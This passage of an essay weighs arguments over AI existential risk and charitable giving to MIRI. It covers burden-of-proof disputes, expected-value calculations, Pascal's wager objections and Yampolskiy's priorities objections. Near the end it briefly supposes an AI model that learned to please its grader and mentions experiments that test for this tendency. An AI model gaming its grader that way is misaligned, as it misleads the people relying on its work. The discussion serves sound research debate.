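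Häggström had in mind two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had attacked his book and Bostrom's at a seminar. They disagreed about whether human technology could reach superintelligence by 2100. Lappin and Dubhashi treated "it can't" like "all swans are white", as a claim that is safe to believe until somebody builds a superintelligence, and dismissed all evidence to the contrary as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström pointed out that an opponent could reverse the argument. If superintelligence is out of reach, some obstacle must exist, and we should assume there is none until somebody demonstrates it. He endorsed neither version. He held that both hypotheses are claims about the world and that people should weigh the evidence for each.

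Dubhashi retorted that nobody takes into account the chance that a black hole will appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had examined that danger and published strong arguments that it is tiny, whereas nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi and Lappin had also contradicted themselves in a passage that *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes, writing that a meaningful estimate of the probability of the singularity is difficult to compute but that the probability is "exceedingly small".

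Häggström's reply has limits. Treating two hypotheses even-handedly doesn't make them equally likely, and a scenario with many steps should start with a lower probability than its denial. His example was whether superintelligence is attainable, which is no longer the most doubtful part of Bostrom's case. His argument works less well for extinction, a specific outcome that needs more support than the general claim that something else will happen.

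In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shifts the burden of proof to AI developers, arguing that they must show their products to be safe, as other manufacturers do. He admits that such proof may be unattainable and that the best anyone can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If no developer could meet the standard, it would amount to a ban. Yampolskiy does suggest a moratorium on AGI, which may be a good idea, but justifying one requires weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, not just deciding who bears the burden of proof.

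### What a donation might buy

Hickey ended the LessWrong exchange by recognizing that "What can I know?" and "What must I do?" are separate questions. Donors face the second, and they usually approach it through expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project that cuts the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while one that cuts it by one in a trillion saves 0.008.

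MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years, and that sum makes the problem concrete:

| Cut in the chance of 8 billion deaths | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life at $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $750 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $7,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $750,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | $750 million |

A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should give to MIRI only if the $6 million reduces the risk by more than about one in 6.7 million. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction worthwhile, but it wouldn't help anyone find out how large the reduction is.

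Nobody has measured that number, which depends on the probability of catastrophe and the share of it that the money removes. Most of the public argument is about the probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The question covers permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Human answers vary widely, and letting the models reason for longer mostly widened their uncertainty. The models learned from text in which people guess at the same probability, so the 10% is not a measurement. If it is right, and all of it is extinction, the donation would have to remove one part in 100,000 of the danger to reach the top row of the table. The survey doesn't estimate how much a donation would remove.

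*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* accepts that reducing existential risk is a noble goal, but argues that there is too much uncertainty to calculate either the risk from AI or the effect of charitable work such as MIRI's, and that data this uncertain supports no conclusions.

A donor who keeps the money is also making a bet, but that doesn't answer the strongest form of the objection, which is that the work might do harm. Safety research could help a developer build a more powerful system, and publicity could draw more companies into the race. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by as much. With 8 billion people at risk, it saves 1,600 lives in expectation. If those chances are reversed, it causes 1,600 deaths in expectation. Multiplying by the world's population increases the possible harm as much as the possible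 benefit.

A good argument for working on AI risk therefore doesn't by itself justify funding a particular charity. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of MIRI under its earlier name, asks whether the institute has a well-argued case that its work is beneficial as well as important. Its author hoped supporters would move their money to other ways of doing good if the objections were sound and the institute didn't change.

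Some critics compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however unlikely God is. Defenders in the thread that Hickey started called this a caricature. One of them wrote that surgery to prevent a 50% chance of death is no Pascal's wager, though buying a pill with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being magical would be. People who worry about AI put the risk at 10% or more. This answers the critics on the size of the danger, but a single donor's effect on it may still be tiny. *AI Risk Skepticism* does use Pascal's reasoning, however, when it argues that the mathematics goes against the sceptics if even the tiniest probability "is multiplied by the infinite value of the Universe". That reasoning is useless for choosing between projects, because anything with some chance of saving the universe would have the same infinite value.

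With finite numbers, AI work doesn't always have the highest expected value. Donald Hobson, another participant in the thread, imagined someone very good at preventing engineered pandemics. If this person works on biosecurity, the chance of doom is 6% from AI and 5% from bioweapons. If they switch to AI safety, the AI figure falls to 5.9% and the bioweapons figure rises to 20%. They should therefore stay in biosecurity, even though the AI risk is real.

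### Whether to wait

Other critics accept that the problem may be real but argue that it can wait. Yampolskiy calls these "priorities objections," one of six categories in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He advocates AI safety research and acknowledges that he would benefit if the field flourished. His language also reflects this position, since he calls people who reject all concern about AI "deniers" and compares them to climate change deniers.

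He lists five objections about priorities: superintelligence is too far off, a slow takeoff would leave time to prepare, there is no obvious path from current AI to AGI, present AI harms should come first, and other problems matter more. His main reply to the objections about timing is that safety may take even longer to develop than superintelligence. If preparation takes 30 years and superintelligence arrives in 20, waiting until we understand it better guarantees that we will be late. This is a good reply, and the 2026 forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon make it stronger.

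But starting early doesn't ensure success. MIRI says it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, then turned to warning about the risk. Even after two decades, it concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The need for preparation time is therefore a reason to start early on work that can succeed, but donors still have to judge which work that is.

Yampolskiy's answer to people with other priorities is less convincing. He argues that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other problems, so money for AI safety indirectly helps with them. This assumes the safety work succeeds, so someone who doubts that it will has no reason to take money away from work on pandemics.

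He describes the objection about present harms but doesn't answer it separately. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites two people who make it: Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk, and Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that current issues deserve our full attention. Present harms, unlike future ones, are certain, which is a good reason to spend money on addressing them. But that doesn't justify spending nothing on a danger that could be much larger, unless the two compete for the same money and people.

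Some research is useful whether or not the claims about superintelligence are right. For example, an AI model that had learned to please its grader would be a nuisance to anyone who relied on its work. Experiments that look for this tendency also address the complaint in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, which says that the way to reduce uncertainty is to build models of the domain and test them empirically. That argument supports funding experiments on how training shapes what AI models pursue, and it counts against the abstract mathematics that MIRI was asking donors to support in 2014.
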